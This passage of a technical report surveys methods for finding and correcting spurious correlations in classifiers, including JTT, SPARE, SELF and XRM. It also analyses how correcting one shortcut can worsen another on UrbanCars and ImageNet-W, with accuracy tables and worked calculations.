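The example leaves out noise in the features, depth and pretraining. Noise would spread the margins out, so a few minority examples would have negative margins even below the threshold. The model could also fit minority examples by memorising their noise, whereas here they can leave the error set only if the model learns the genuine evidence. In a deep network, the strengths of the two features change as the network learns, and pretraining may have made one of them much stronger before training begins.

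### How long to train the identification model

In 2021, Liu and colleagues varied the training time $T$ of JTT's identification model on Waterbirds between 20 and 100 epochs. The final model's worst-group accuracy was high for $T$ between 40 and 60 and lower outside that range. They attribute the drop to less informative error sets.

The drop at long training times is consistent with memorisation. As training continues, the identification model fits more of the 240 minority images, so fewer remain in the error set. Liu and colleagues stop training early to prevent this.

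The drop at short training times probably has a different cause, which is that the model hasn't yet learned enough about the majority. In the extreme case, it would classify every bird as a landbird, the more common class. The error set would then be all 1,113 waterbirds, only 56 of which are on land, and would contain none of the landbirds on water. With an upweight factor of 100, waterbirds would outnumber landbirds by about 30 to 1 in the second round.

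*Discovering Environments with XRM* (Pezeshki, Bouchacourt and colleagues, 2023) reports that, on Waterbirds, earlier methods that infer groups from training errors reached 79% worst-group accuracy with exactly the right stopping point and 68% without early stopping.

The right stopping point also differs between setups. Sagawa and colleagues' network misclassified nearly all of its worst Waterbirds training group after one pass, whereas JTT needed at least 40 passes to produce a good error set. Liu and colleagues could find a suitable $T$ only because they had group labels on their validation data.

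### Which feature the network learns first

Liu and colleagues left open why models that stop early rely on the spurious attribute so consistently. Yang, Dziugaite and colleagues (2023), in *Identifying Spurious Biases Early in Training through the Lens of Simplicity Bias*, gave a partial answer. They analysed a wide two-layer network, which behaves almost like a linear model in its first training steps. During that phase, the genuine evidence $v_c$ and the spurious attribute $v_s$ contribute to the output for class $c$ in proportion to

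$$\lVert v_c\rVert^2\,\frac{n_c}{n}\qquad\text{and}\qquad\lVert v_s\rVert^2\,\frac{n_{c,s}-n_{c',s}}{n}$$

Here $n_c$ is the number of training examples in the class, $n_{c,s}$ is the number of those that have the attribute, and $n_{c',s}$ is the number of examples in the other class that have it. With two classes of equal size, the two quantities being compared become $s_c^2/2$ and $(2p-1)s_a^2/2$. This is the same comparison as in the two-feature example, so the threshold isn't specific to logistic regression.

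Yang and colleagues also analyse a later phase, in which noise matters. They define a feature's noise-to-signal ratio as its standard deviation divided by its strength. By the end of the nearly linear phase, the genuine evidence contributes at most about $\sqrt{2}\,R_s/R_c$ to the output on majority examples, where $R_s$ and $R_c$ are the ratios for the attribute and the genuine evidence. If $R_s$ is a tenth of $R_c$, the bound is about 0.14, with labels of +1 and −1. A background with little noise can therefore dominate the output even if birds are the more reliable guide to the label. If the minority groups are small, the network later overfits them using more complicated functions. This memorisation empties JTT's error set.

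Strength and noise aren't the only things that decide which feature comes first. Qiu, Kuang and Goel (2024), in *Complexity Matters*, varied how hard each feature is to compute. Their inputs are strings of +1s and −1s. One block of the string determines the label through a fixed function, and another block determines the spurious attribute through an easier function that agrees with the label in a chosen share of examples. They used two kinds of function:

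- A parity function multiplies all the numbers in its block together. No part of the block gives any hint of the answer, so long parities are very hard to learn.
- A staircase function takes the sign of $x_1+x_1x_2+x_1x_2x_3+\dots$, so a network can learn it one term at a time. Qiu and colleagues consider this closer to how networks learn real data.

For parities, they calculated how strongly the gradient points towards each feature before training starts. Correlation contributes the same factor of $2p-1$. Complexity has a much larger effect, because each extra input in a parity weakens its initial signal by a factor of about $\sqrt{n}$, where $n$ is now the length of the whole string. An attribute a few inputs simpler than the genuine feature can therefore have a far stronger initial signal.

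Once the network has learned the attribute, it learns the genuine feature more slowly. Qiu and colleagues show that, under simplifying assumptions, the gradient towards the genuine feature shrinks to $4p(1-p)$ of its usual size, which is 19% at 95% agreement. This slowdown creates the long period in which the network gets the majority right and the minority wrong.

On the staircase functions, however, the network learned the genuine and spurious features at the same time, so there was no clear period in which to collect errors. Qiu and colleagues ran JTT and SPARE (Yang and colleagues' method, explained below) and measured how well the inferred minority matched the real one using the Jaccard score, which is the number of examples in both sets divided by the number in either. Both methods found the minority on the parity data. On the staircase data, and on a difficult set of "domino" images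 that each join two unrelated pictures, the best score stayed below 0.5 and upweighting didn't improve worst-group accuracy.

The Jaccard scores alone would be only weak evidence that the methods failed. Based on the group counts given earlier, JTT's error set on Waterbirds has a score of only about 0.3, yet JTT raised worst-group accuracy there by 14 points. It is stronger evidence that the final model didn't improve at all.

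The absolute difficulty of the task also matters. *Spurious Correlations and Where to Find Them* (2023) describes an experiment on synthetic data that varied the complexity of the true boundary between the classes. A model of fixed size relied more on the spurious attribute as the boundary became more complex, and larger models relied on it less. When the boundary was simple, the model did not use the attribute even if it was strongly correlated with the genuine feature.

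This suggests that Waterbirds is an unusually favourable case for JTT. The difference between a forest and a lake is much simpler than the difference between a gull and a woodpecker, and the background matches the bird type 95% of the time.

### Weaker correlations in real data

Correlations outside purpose-built benchmarks tend to be weaker. Kuang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Debiasing*, measure this in two steps. The magnitude of a bias is the divergence between the overall distribution of labels and the distribution among examples with a particular attribute value $a$:

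$$\rho_a=\mathrm{KL}\big(P(y),\,P(y\mid a)\big)=\sum_y P(y)\log\frac{P(y)}{P(y\mid a)}$$

This is zero if the attribute value gives no information about the label. The prevalence of bias is the share of examples whose attribute value has a magnitude above some threshold.

With a threshold of 0.1, Kuang and colleagues find a prevalence of 1 in the standard benchmarks they examine. The prevalence is only 0.08 for gender and skateboards in COCO, a large collection of internet photographs, and 0.15 for race and predicted risk in COMPAS, a dataset of scores from a commercial tool that predicts reoffending. Most examples in these two datasets neither follow nor break the correlation, because their attribute value does little to predict the label.

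They argue that methods built on a deliberately biased first model depend on high prevalence and fail without it. The same measure is easy to calculate for the four datasets that JTT was tested on, using the group sizes that LaBonte and colleagues list. These figures are new calculations with natural logarithms:

| Dataset | Magnitude for each attribute value | Prevalence |
|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | land 0.43, water 0.96 | 1.00 |
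| CelebA | men 0.18, women 0.03 | 0.42 |
| MultiNLI | negation 0.41, no negation 0.003 | 0.07 |
| CivilComments | some identity mentioned 0.010, none 0.007 | 0 |

Only Waterbirds, the one artificial dataset of the four, has a strong bias throughout. This matches JTT's error sets, where the shortcut accounted for a large part of the errors only on Waterbirds.

Kuang and colleagues also explain why high prevalence should be rare. They prove that both values of a two-valued attribute can be strongly biased only if the attribute is split in about the same proportions as the label. In CelebA, women make up 58% of the people and blond people make up 15%. Even if every blond person were a woman, only 26% of women would be blond, so being a woman could not be a strong sign of blond hair.

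Weak correlations hurt JTT in two ways. The table below combines the threshold from the two-feature example with Qiu and colleagues' formula for how much the attribute slows the learning of the genuine feature:

| Attribute agrees with label | Strength the attribute needs, relative to the genuine evidence | Speed of learning the genuine feature, relative to no correlation |
|---|---|---|
| 99.5% | 1.005 | 2% |
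| 95% | 1.05 | 19% |
| 75% | 1.41 | 75% |
| 60% | 2.24 | 96% |

As the correlation weakens, the attribute has to be stronger for the model to misclassify the minority at all. Even if the attribute is strong enough, the model learns the genuine feature at nearly full speed, so the minority probably stays in the error set for less time.

Even a weak shortcut can do harm that needs fixing, because Kuang and colleagues note that models still pick up biases of surprisingly low magnitude. The noise-free example is an exception, since a model below the threshold gets every minority example right.

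### Clustering early outputs

Yang and colleagues designed SPARE to find minority examples that the model has classified correctly. In the two-feature example with $p=0.75$ and both features equally strong, the early margins are proportional to 1.5 for majority examples and 0.5 for minority examples. Both are positive, so JTT's error set would be empty. But the margins form two separate groups, and the lower group is the minority.

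SPARE works as follows:

1. Train a model in the ordinary way for a very short time, usually one or two epochs if it is pretrained.
2. Within each class, cluster the training examples by the model's outputs. A standard measure of how well separated the clusters are (the silhouette score) decides how many there should be.
3. Train the final model, sampling examples from small clusters more often and examples from large clusters less often. The silhouette score also decides how strongly to rebalance.

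SPARE avoids memorisation because it acts so early. It also helps when the attribute is too weak to cause errors, as long as the attribute still shifts the outputs by more than the noise does. In Yang and colleagues' analysis, the gap between majority and minority outputs grows with the attribute's strength and with the difference in size between the two groups.

These were the worst-group accuracies in their tests:

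| Dataset | Ordinary training | JTT | SPARE | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coloured digits (five classes) | 0.0% | 74.5% | 83.0% | 78.5% |
| Waterbirds | 62.6% | 83.1% | 91.6% | 89.9% |
| CelebA | 47.7% | 81.5% | 90.3% | 88.9% |

When Yang and colleagues used SPARE's groups in JTT's second round on Waterbirds, worst-group accuracy was 86.2%. So about 3 points of SPARE's 8.5-point gain come from identifying the minority more accurately, and the rest come from how it rebalances.

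Yang and colleagues also tried SPARE on Restricted ImageNet, a set of photographs in nine broad classes with no known spurious attribute. Clustering revealed that the model associated green leaves with insects and misclassified many frogs as insects. After labelling the backgrounds by hand, they found that SPARE had identified 92.8% of the minority examples, compared with 82.6% for JTT. Accuracy on the frog minority rose from 80.8% to 92.3%. However, all the accuracies they report for this group are multiples of 1/26, so the test set probably contains only 26 such frogs, which would make the improvement three images.

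That experiment used a network without pretraining, and the clusters appeared around the eighth epoch instead of the first or second. Pretraining therefore seems to move the useful period much earlier, so a stopping time chosen for one kind of network could easily miss that period in the other.

SPARE cannot check whether a small cluster reflects a spurious attribute. A waterbird on water that is mislabelled as a landbird has an output typical of waterbirds, so it would stand out among the examples labelled as landbirds and probably end up in the same cluster as the genuine landbirds on water. The method still needs the attribute to visibly affect the early outputs, which may be why it failed on the staircase and domino data.

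A more recent clustering method gives up SPARE's main advantage. Li, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Let Samples Speak*, take the representations from a trained network and treat an example as a minority example if it lies closer to the average of another class than to the average of its own. They prove that, in a two-class model much like the two-feature example, this separates the groups if

$$(2p-1)^2B^4>1$$

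where $B$ is the strength of the attribute relative to the genuine evidence. Taking the fourth root gives exactly the threshold above, about 1.05 at 95% agreement and 1.41 at 75%. The two agree because the first step of logistic regression also compares each example with the class averages. Li and colleagues report an average gain of 20 points in worst-group accuracy over ordinary training, but their rule for finding the minority should fail on weak attributes just as JTT's does. They accept this limit, on the grounds that a model becomes biased only if the spurious feature is the stronger one.

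### Disagreement between an early and a final model

One version of SELF, the last-layer method from 2023 that collapsed under label noise on Waterbirds, selects examples by how much two copies of the network differ in their predictions, rather than by errors. LaBonte and colleagues save one copy early in training and another at the end. They run both on held-out data and select the examples with the largest KL divergence between the two sets of predicted probabilities. They then fine-tune the last layer of the final network on these examples, with the classes balanced.

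The margin formula from Wang and colleagues shows why minority examples might stand out. Suppose that between the two copies, the network's weight on the genuine evidence changes by $\Delta\alpha$ and its weight on the attribute changes by $\Delta\beta$. Apart from noise, an example's margin changes by

$$\Delta\alpha\,\lVert u\rVert^2+Q\,\Delta\beta\,\lVert v\rVert^2$$

where $Q$ is +1 for majority examples and −1 for minority examples. If the network shifts from the background to the bird, $\Delta\alpha$ is positive and $\Delta\beta$ is negative. The two terms then partly cancel for the majority and add up for the minority. The same is true if the network shifts from the bird to the background. LaBonte and colleagues prove a result along these lines for a linear last layer, in which disagreement is higher on minority examples whichever copy relies more on the attribute.

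Models don't always learn examples in the order JTT assumes. On CivilComments, LaBonte and colleagues found that worst-group accuracy fell as training went on. The early model was less biased than the final one, so its errors were a poor predictor of the final model's errors.

Their worst-group accuracies for different ways of selecting the examples were:

| Selected examples | Waterbirds | CelebA | CivilComments | MultiNLI |
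|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 91.1% | 80.2% | 80.5% | 65.0% |
| Highest loss, final model | 92.6% | 83.0% | 62.7% | 72.2% |
| Highest loss, early model | 92.2% | 80.4% | 65.8% | 73.3% |
| Most disagreement | 93.0% | 83.9% | 79.1% | 70.7% |

Disagreement is the only rule in the table that does reasonably well on all four datasets. But on CivilComments it did no better than random selection, so that result shows only that it avoids the harm done by selecting high-loss examples. The differences on Waterbirds are small because its held-out images lack the spurious correlation. On MultiNLI, selecting by loss worked slightly better than disagreement.

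SELF uses held-out data, which the network cannot have memorised. If the network shows no early preference for the attribute, SELF helps only if that changes later in training. If both copies of the network rely on the attribute to the same modest extent, they will agree about most minority examples, and SELF will have few disagreements to select from.

The selection rule doesn't use labels, so an engineer can select the examples first and then label only those. In LaBonte and colleagues' experiments, that meant labeling fewer than 3% of the held-out set.

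### Errors on held-out halves of the training data

XRM, which Pezeshki and colleagues proposed in 2023, also relies on held-out data but doesn't need a separate set. It splits the training data into two random halves and trains one network on each. Every training example is then new to one of the two networks, so that network can't classify it correctly just by having memorised it.

Holding out data isn't enough by itself. Pezeshki and colleagues point out that an ordinary network already gets about 62% of the worst group right on the Waterbirds test set, so held-out errors would miss about half of the minority. XRM therefore makes the two networks more biased as they train. At each step, it may replace an example's label with the class that the held-out network predicts. The probability of a replacement is

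$$\left(q-\frac{1}{k}\right)\frac{k}{k-1}$$

where $q$ is the held-out network's confidence in its prediction and $k$ is the number of classes. With two classes, a prediction made with 50% confidence never changes the label, and one made with 90% confidence changes it 80% of the time.

Suppose one network confidently classifies a waterbird on land as a landbird. XRM will probably relabel that image as a landbird for the other network, which then trains on one fewer exception to the rule that birds on land are landbirds. That second network becomes more biased and makes more confident mistakes on the first network's images, and the cycle repeats. Pezeshki and colleagues call this an echo chamber.

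After training, XRM flags every example that at least one network misclassifies relative to its original label. This splits each class into a flagged and an unflagged group, which group DRO can use in place of human annotations. XRM chooses its settings by selecting the run that ended with the most changed labels, so it needs no group labels at any stage.

The first three columns below give worst-group accuracies for group DRO with different sources of groups. The last is JTT when its settings are also chosen without group labels:

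| Dataset | Classes as groups | XRM's groups | Human annotations | JTT without group labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 67.3% | 88.1% | 86.5% | 71.2% |
| CelebA | 68.4% | 89.1% | 88.3% | 48.3% |
| MultiNLI | 68.6% | 72.1% | 73.4% | 65.1% |
| CivilComments | 66.6% | 72.2% | 73.8% | 51.0% |

On average, XRM's groups are as good as the human ones. Much of JTT's deficit in the last column comes from poorly chosen settings, so the comparison overstates how much better XRM's groups are than a well-tuned error set. Without group labels, the bias amplification method of Li, Liu and Hu, which also starts from a biased first model, averaged 79.8% over the four datasets, compared with 80.4% for XRM.

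Pezeshki and colleagues report that both the held-out halves and the label changes are essential. The halves deal with memorisation. The label changes strengthen an existing preference for the attribute, so they can help when that preference is too weak to make the model misclassify the whole minority. But they only work if the model already makes some confident mistakes. In the noise-free two-feature example, an attribute below the threshold would cause no held-out errors on the minority, so XRM would have no mistakes to amplify.

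Holding out data may also make label noise more of a problem, because XRM's held-out network has had no chance to memorise a wrong label. It should predict the true class, and XRM will then flag the example. Pezeshki and colleagues mention that CrossSplit, a method for noisy labels, uses confident held-out mistakes similarly but treats them as signs of a wrong label.

Pezeshki and colleagues also tested what happens when the simpler feature is the reliable one. They built two sets of coloured digits whose pooled training data are statistically identical. In both, the label matches the digit's shape in 75% of cases and its colour in 85%. At test time, shape stays reliable in one set and colour in the other, while the unreliable feature matches the label only 10% of the time.

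| Reliable feature | Ordinary training | XRM with group DRO | Best possible using the reliable feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shape | 37% | 71% | 75% |
| Colour | 85% | 57% | 85% |

XRM treats whatever the networks learn first as the shortcut. This nearly doubles accuracy if colour is spurious but lowers it by 28 points if it isn't. The training data are the same in both cases, so no method can determine from them which feature to trust, and an engineer needs some knowledge of the task to decide whether to use XRM.

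## Several spurious attributes: why correcting one can strengthen another

JTT, Learning from Failure and XRM all treat whatever a network learns first as the shortcut. If the data contain two shortcuts, the network's errors mostly occur where the one it learned first fails. The second round of training then corrects only that shortcut, and the new model can do worse than the old one wherever the other shortcut misleads. *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma* (Li, Evtimov and colleagues, 2022) names this problem after the arcade game in which hitting one mole makes another pop up.

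### UrbanCars and its three gaps

Li and colleagues built a dataset called UrbanCars to study the problem. Each image shows a car pasted onto a background, with a second object to its right. The task is to tell urban cars, such as sedans and hatchbacks, from country cars, such as trucks and vans. The background is also either urban (an alley or crosswalk) or country (a forest road or field road). The second object is either urban (a fire hydrant or stop sign) or country (a cow or horse).

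In the training data, the background matches the car's class 95% of the time. The object also matches it 95% of the time, independently of the background. This divides the 8,000 training images as follows, with the two classes of car combined in each row:

| Background | Object | Share of training data | Images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common for the class | Common | 90.25% | 7,220 |
| Uncommon | Common | 4.75% | 380 |
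| Common | Uncommon | 4.75% | 380 |
| Uncommon | Uncommon | 0.25% | 20 |

In the test set, every combination is equally frequent. Li and colleagues first compute an in-distribution accuracy, which weights each group by its share of the training data. They then subtract the accuracy on three sets of test images:

- The background gap uses images where only the background is uncommon.
- The object gap uses images where only the object is uncommon.
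- The combined gap uses images where both are uncommon.

A gap of 15 means that accuracy is 15 points lower on those images than in distribution.

They introduced the gaps because worst-group accuracy can hide the problem. A model trained the ordinary way does by far the worst on images where both attributes are uncommon, so its worst-group accuracy depends almost entirely on those images. If a model stops using the background but still uses the object, it will do better on them, because only one shortcut now misleads it. But it may do worse when only the object is uncommon, because the background used to help it get those images right. Worst-group accuracy rises, and the new failures don't show up in it.

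JTT raised worst-group accuracy on UrbanCars in two papers. *Inference Dynamics* (Wang and Lu, 2026) reports a rise from 47.7% to 65.0%, and *Peel, Don't Whack* (Alavi, 2026) reports a rise from 20.0% to 71.2% under different training settings. In Alavi's experiment, however, JTT closed the background gap but widened the object gap to 16.4 points.

### How upweighting can switch the shortcut

A short calculation shows how this can happen. It is original to this report and assumes very simple identification models.

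Suppose the identification model uses only the background. Its error set is then the 5% of images with an uncommon background. An upweight factor of 19 gives those images the same total weight in the second round as the other 95%. The background now matches the class half the time, so it no longer helps predict the class. But 95% of the images in the error set have a common object, just like the rest of the data, so the object still matches the class 95% of the time. A final model that favors easy rules is therefore likely to use the object.

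Suppose the final model relies on the object, and an engineer runs another round using its errors, which are the 5% of images with an uncommon object. Upweighting these images instead makes the object useless for predicting the label and restores the background's accuracy to 95%, so the next model may rely on the background again.

A model that uses both shortcuts, along with some evidence from the car, could behave very differently. If it fails only when both attributes are uncommon, its error set is 0.25% of the data, and upweighting that set weakens both links at once. The table gives the weight of each kind of image in the second round, with $\lambda=19$ in each case:

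| Background / object | Original data | Errors of a background-only model | Errors of an object-only model | Errors only when both are uncommon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common / common | 90.25 | 90.25 | 90.25 | 90.25 |
| Uncommon / common | 4.75 | 90.25 | 4.75 | 4.75 |
| Common / uncommon | 4.75 | 4.75 | 90.25 | 4.75 |
| Uncommon / uncommon | 0.25 | 4.75 | 4.75 | 4.75 |
| *Background matches class* | 95% | 50% | 95% | 91% |
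| *Object matches class* | 95% | 95% | 50% | 91% |

In the last column, a larger factor weakens both links further. Each attribute matches the class 76% of the time at $\lambda=100$ and 50% at $\lambda=361$.

This last kind of error set would be fragile because it contains only 20 of the 8,000 images. If the model also misclassified 1% of the other images for unrelated reasons, those roughly 80 errors would outnumber the useful ones four to one.

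The switching back and forth also depends on the engineer discarding the old weights after each round. If the engineer instead multiplies the old weights by the new ones, images with one uncommon attribute get a weight of 19 and images with two get a weight of 361. Each of the four rows then has a total weight of 90.25, and neither attribute predicts the class. The version of JTT that refreshes its error set during training replaces the old set, so it wouldn't get this benefit.

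### Why the other gap widens

The calculation shows that the object remains a good clue after the background is corrected. But the object was just as good a clue in the original data, so the calculation doesn't yet explain why a model should do worse than before when the object is uncommon.

Alavi gives an explanation for a linear classifier. (The work is a preprint, and its author discloses using AI tools to develop much of the theory and the experiments, but the result needed here is easy to check by hand.) Suppose the shortcuts and the genuine evidence are independent of one another within each class, and a logistic regression has unlimited training data. If a clue agrees with the label with probability $\rho$, the strength of its vote is

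$$s=\log\frac{\rho}{1-\rho}$$

A group's margin is the strength of the genuine evidence, plus the strength of the shortcuts that agree with the label, minus the strength of those that conflict with it. Removing a shortcut removes its term from the sum and leaves the others unchanged.

On UrbanCars, the background and object shortcuts each have a strength of 2.94. Suppose the car itself indicates the right class in 90% of images, which gives it a strength of 2.20. For images of typical cars where only the object is uncommon, the two shortcuts cancel out and the margin is 2.20. Removing the background shortcut lowers the margin to 2.20 − 2.94 = −0.75, so the model misclassifies a group it used to get right. When both attributes are uncommon, the same correction improves the worst-case margin from −3.69 to −0.75.

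In general, removing a shortcut with strength $s_j$ causes a correctly classified group to be misclassified exactly when the shortcut agrees with the group's label and the group's margin $M$ satisfies $0<M\le s_j$. Alavi calls this a loss of accidental support. In the worst case, every uncorrected shortcut conflicts with the label, so removing one always raises the margin.

In this model, the weight on the object never increases. The object gap widens only because the background no longer counteracts the object. Saying that the correction "strengthens" the object shortcut is therefore slightly misleading here, although the object's share of the total weight does grow.

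Real networks may also come to rely more on the object in absolute terms. Qiu and colleagues found that learning a spurious attribute slows the learning of the genuine feature. By the same reasoning, a network that can't use the background should learn the object faster. The three gaps don't distinguish this from a simple loss of support.

The same linear model can show what JTT's upweight factor does. If the identification model uses only the background, upweighting its errors by $\lambda$ changes the strength of the background's vote from $\log 19$ to $\log(19/\lambda)$. The object's vote stays at $\log 19$. The next table, also a new calculation, shows how often the car would have to point to the right class for the final model to classify typical cars correctly:

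| Upweight factor | Only background uncommon | Only object uncommon | Both uncommon |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (ordinary training) | more than 50% | more than 50% | 99.7% |
| 19 | no minimum above 50% | 95% | 95% |
| 100 | no minimum above 50% | 99.0% | 78% |

At $\lambda=100$, the factor that Li and colleagues used for JTT on UrbanCars, the background's effect reverses. A common background now counts against the correct class, which makes images in which only the object is uncommon even harder to classify. If the error set had contained only the images with two uncommon attributes, the same factor would have helped those images just as much (the last column would still be 78%) without harming the other two groups.

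Alavi's guarantee that the worst case improves holds only if the correction removes the shortcut exactly. In the calculation for JTT, a factor above 361 would make the worst case worse than it is under ordinary training.

Alavi also tested the theory on networks by editing shortcuts out of the training images. One test used a version of Waterbirds with two shortcuts, a background that matched the class 95% of the time and a watermark that matched it 90% of the time:

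| Shortcuts edited out | Accuracy when only the watermark misleads | Accuracy when only the background misleads | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 97.3% | 91.9% | 66.5% |
| Background | 93.5% | not listed | 93.4% |
| Watermark | not listed | 86.2% | 85.8% |
| Both | not listed | not listed | 98.2% |

The side effects are small, at 4 to 6 points, because a pretrained network recognises the birds quite well. They were much larger in a test on small photographs of cats and dogs with four added shortcuts, where the genuine evidence was weaker than every shortcut. When one shortcut agreed with the label and another misled, removing the first lowered accuracy by 32.7 points on average. With eight shortcuts, removing four lowered accuracy by 42.4 points on images where only the other four misled.

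JTT's worst-group accuracy on the cats-and-dogs dataset was 0.2%. An image in which all four shortcuts mislead is expected once in 160,000 training images. The training set had 8,000, so it probably contained no such images for JTT to upweight.

### How error-based methods did on UrbanCars

Li and colleagues tested JTT, Learning from Failure and two related methods on UrbanCars. EIIL (environment inference for invariant learning) uses an early-stopped model to infer group labels, which they then gave to group DRO. DebiAN trains the model that finds the shortcut and the model that avoids it together, instead of fixing the first one in advance. They averaged six runs, and for JTT and EIIL they tried identification models trained for one and for two epochs:

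| Method | In-distribution accuracy | Background gap | Object gap | Combined gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 97.6% | 15.3 | 11.2 | 69.2 |
| Learning from Failure | 97.2% | 11.6 | 18.4 | 63.2 |
| JTT, one epoch | 95.9% | 8.1 | 13.3 | 40.1 |
| EIIL, one epoch | 95.5% | 4.2 | 24.7 | 44.9 |
| JTT, two epochs | 94.6% | 23.3 | 5.3 | 52.1 |
| EIIL, two epochs | 95.5% | 21.5 | 6.8 | 49.6 |
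| DebiAN | 98.0% | 14.9 | 10.5 | 69.0 |

(Their appendix gives a combined gap of 37.6 for JTT at one epoch.)

Learning from Failure, JTT and EIIL each reduced one of the two single-attribute gaps and widened the other. When the identification model was trained for one epoch, the background gap shrank and the object gap grew. With two epochs, JTT and EIIL did the reverse. DebiAN widened neither gap but had little effect.

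The combined gap shrank for every method, by up to 29 points. When both attributes were uncommon, JTT at one epoch got about 56% of images right, compared with 28% for ordinary training. For an engineer who cares most about those images, JTT was a large improvement despite the side effect.

The size of the side effect varies a lot. EIIL at one epoch lowered accuracy on images with only an uncommon object from 86.4% to 70.8%, which is hard to attribute to chance. JTT at one epoch lowered it to 82.6%. About 125 of the 500 test images are in this category, so JTT's drop is roughly five images. Alavi's later result, in which JTT also widened the object gap, makes it more likely that this drop is real.

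Li and colleagues attribute the reversal to the order in which the model learns the two shortcuts during ordinary training. After one epoch, the model's predictions agreed with the background in 82.6% of validation images and with the object in 60.6%, where 50% would mean the model ignored the attribute. After two epochs, both figures were close to 71%. The errors after one epoch should therefore mainly reveal uncommon backgrounds.

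That explanation fits the results at one epoch better than those at two. If the model relied about equally on both attributes by the second epoch, upweighting its errors should have weakened both links about equally. Instead, JTT more than halved the object gap and increased the background gap by half. The background may be easier to learn, so that the final model relies on it unless the reweighting prevents this. Counting the images with each uncommon attribute in the two error sets would help settle this.

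*Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (2026) reports a similar difficulty with a measure of how easily a network can learn an attribute. If several shortcuts affect the labels, the measure can't detect a shortcut that the network learns later than another.

Training the identification model for longer didn't help. With 40, 50 or 60 epochs, which are reasonable choices on Waterbirds, all three of JTT's gaps on UrbanCars stayed within 1.3 points of those from ordinary training. By then the identification model had probably memorised most of the images with uncommon attributes, so it made few useful errors. The period of training that produces useful errors is evidently very short on UrbanCars, and the dominant shortcut changes during it.

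Adding a second deliberately biased network to Learning from Failure didn't help either. Li and colleagues hoped each biased network would learn a different shortcut, but all three gaps were slightly larger than under ordinary training.

The trade-off also occurs with methods that don't use errors. CutMix, a standard technique that pastes a patch of one training image into another, reduced the object gap from 11.2 to 4.8 but raised the background gap from 15.3 to 45.0. Other methods avoided the trade-off. Spectral decoupling, which penalises large outputs, reduced the object gap to 3.6 and the combined gap to 36.1, and left the background gap almost unchanged at 15.0. Mixup, which blends pairs of images, reduced all three gaps slightly.

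### When only one attribute has labels

JTT's errors reveal each attribute imperfectly, so its results mix two problems, poor identification and the presence of a second shortcut. Li and colleagues separated them by giving the true attribute labels to group DRO and three other methods:

- Domain-independent training learns a separate output layer for each attribute value.
- Subsampling discards images until all groups are the same size.
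- Deep feature reweighting retrains only the last layer on a subsample of that kind.

A negative gap in the table means that the model did better on the uncommon images than in distribution:

| Method | Attributes with labels | In-distribution accuracy | Background gap | Object gap | Combined gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group DRO | both | 91.6% | 10.9 | 3.6 | 16.4 |
| Domain-independent | both | 89.0% | 2.2 | 1.0 | −0.4 |
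| Subsampling | both | 71.1% | 4.7 | 0.3 | 6.3 |
| Deep feature reweighting | both | 89.7% | 10.7 | 6.9 | 45.2 |
| Group DRO | background | 96.0% | 4.2 | 26.9 | 56.5 |
| Domain-independent | background | 94.7% | −2.2 | 27.0 | 25.2 |
| Subsampling | background | 92.6% | −1.3 | 36.4 | 35.8 |
| Deep feature reweighting | background | 97.4% | 9.8 | 13.6 | 58.9 |
| Group DRO | object | 95.7% | 31.4 | 0.5 | 54.9 |
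| Domain-independent | object | 94.2% | 36.1 | −2.8 | 35.8 |
| Subsampling | object | 93.1% | 60.2 | −2.5 | 62.4 |
| Deep feature reweighting | object | 97.4% | 19.1 | 8.6 | 64.9 |

Every method reduced all three gaps when given labels for both attributes, but when given labels for only one, every method reduced that attribute's gap and widened the other's. This is the strongest evidence for the trade-off on UrbanCars, because the pattern holds in all eight cases and most of the changes are large. It also means that identifying one shortcut perfectly makes the side effect worse. JTT's object gap was 13.3, compared with 26.9 for group DRO with true background labels.

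Subsampling on the background label is close to a direct test of the earlier calculation. Like upweighting by 19, it leaves a training set in which the background matches the class 50% of the time and the object matches it 95% of the time. The linear model predicts that the background will then stop mattering, so the object gap and the combined gap should be equal, and they were close, at 36.4 and 35.8. Subsampling on the object label instead gave a background gap of 60.2 and a combined gap of 62.4. The corresponding gaps are also nearly equal under domain-independent training but not under group DRO, which suggests that group DRO only partly removed the labelled shortcut.

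Subsampling exaggerates the harm, though, because it discards most of the data. Balancing on one attribute leaves about 800 of the 8,000 images, and balancing on both leaves about 80, which explains the poor accuracy of 71.1%. With less data, a model learns less about cars and relies more on whatever shortcut remains. Domain-independent training keeps all the images, so its gaps of 27.0 and 36.1 are better estimates of the harm.

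Even the methods that trained without attribute labels benefited from them, because Li and colleagues used validation images labelled for both attributes to choose when to stop training.

### Texture, background and watermarks in ImageNet

UrbanCars is artificial, so Li and colleagues also looked for multiple shortcuts in ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. Earlier work had shown that ImageNet models rely on texture and background. Li and colleagues found a third shortcut, a Chinese watermark across the middle of many training photographs of cartons. The watermark is probably there because the photographs come from the websites of carton factories. None of the carton photographs in the validation set have it.

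ImageNet-W measures the effect by overlaying a transparent watermark on every validation image. The accuracy of a standard network, ResNet-50, dropped from 76.1% to 49.4% on these images, but its accuracy on cartons rose by 40 points. So the model had learned to treat a watermark as a sign of a carton, and both the overall drop and the carton gain measure that reliance.

They compared these with the drop in accuracy on images with altered texture, and with the drop when an object appears on a background from a random class instead of its own class. These are the results when the whole network was trained (smaller is better in the last four columns):

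| Training method | ImageNet accuracy | Overall watermark drop | Carton gain | Texture drop | Background drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 76.1% | 26.7 | 40 | 69.0 | 5.5 |
| On stylised images | 60.2% | 17.3 | 52 | 4.3 | 7.8 |
| Learning from Failure | 70.3% | 17.6 | 40 | 64.3 | 8.1 |
| JTT | 75.6% | 15.7 | 32 | 69.0 | 6.8 |
| EIIL | 65.4% | 19.7 | 42 | 61.3 | 8.7 |
| DebiAN | 74.1% | 20.0 | 30 | 67.5 | 7.3 |

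Stylised images are training photographs repainted in the style of various artworks, which scrambles their texture but preserves their shapes. Training on them nearly eliminated the texture drop but increased the background drop by 2.3 points. The effect on the watermark shortcut depends on the measure. The overall drop shrank from 26.7 to 17.3 points, which suggests the shortcut weakened, but the carton gain rose from 40 to 52, which suggests it strengthened.

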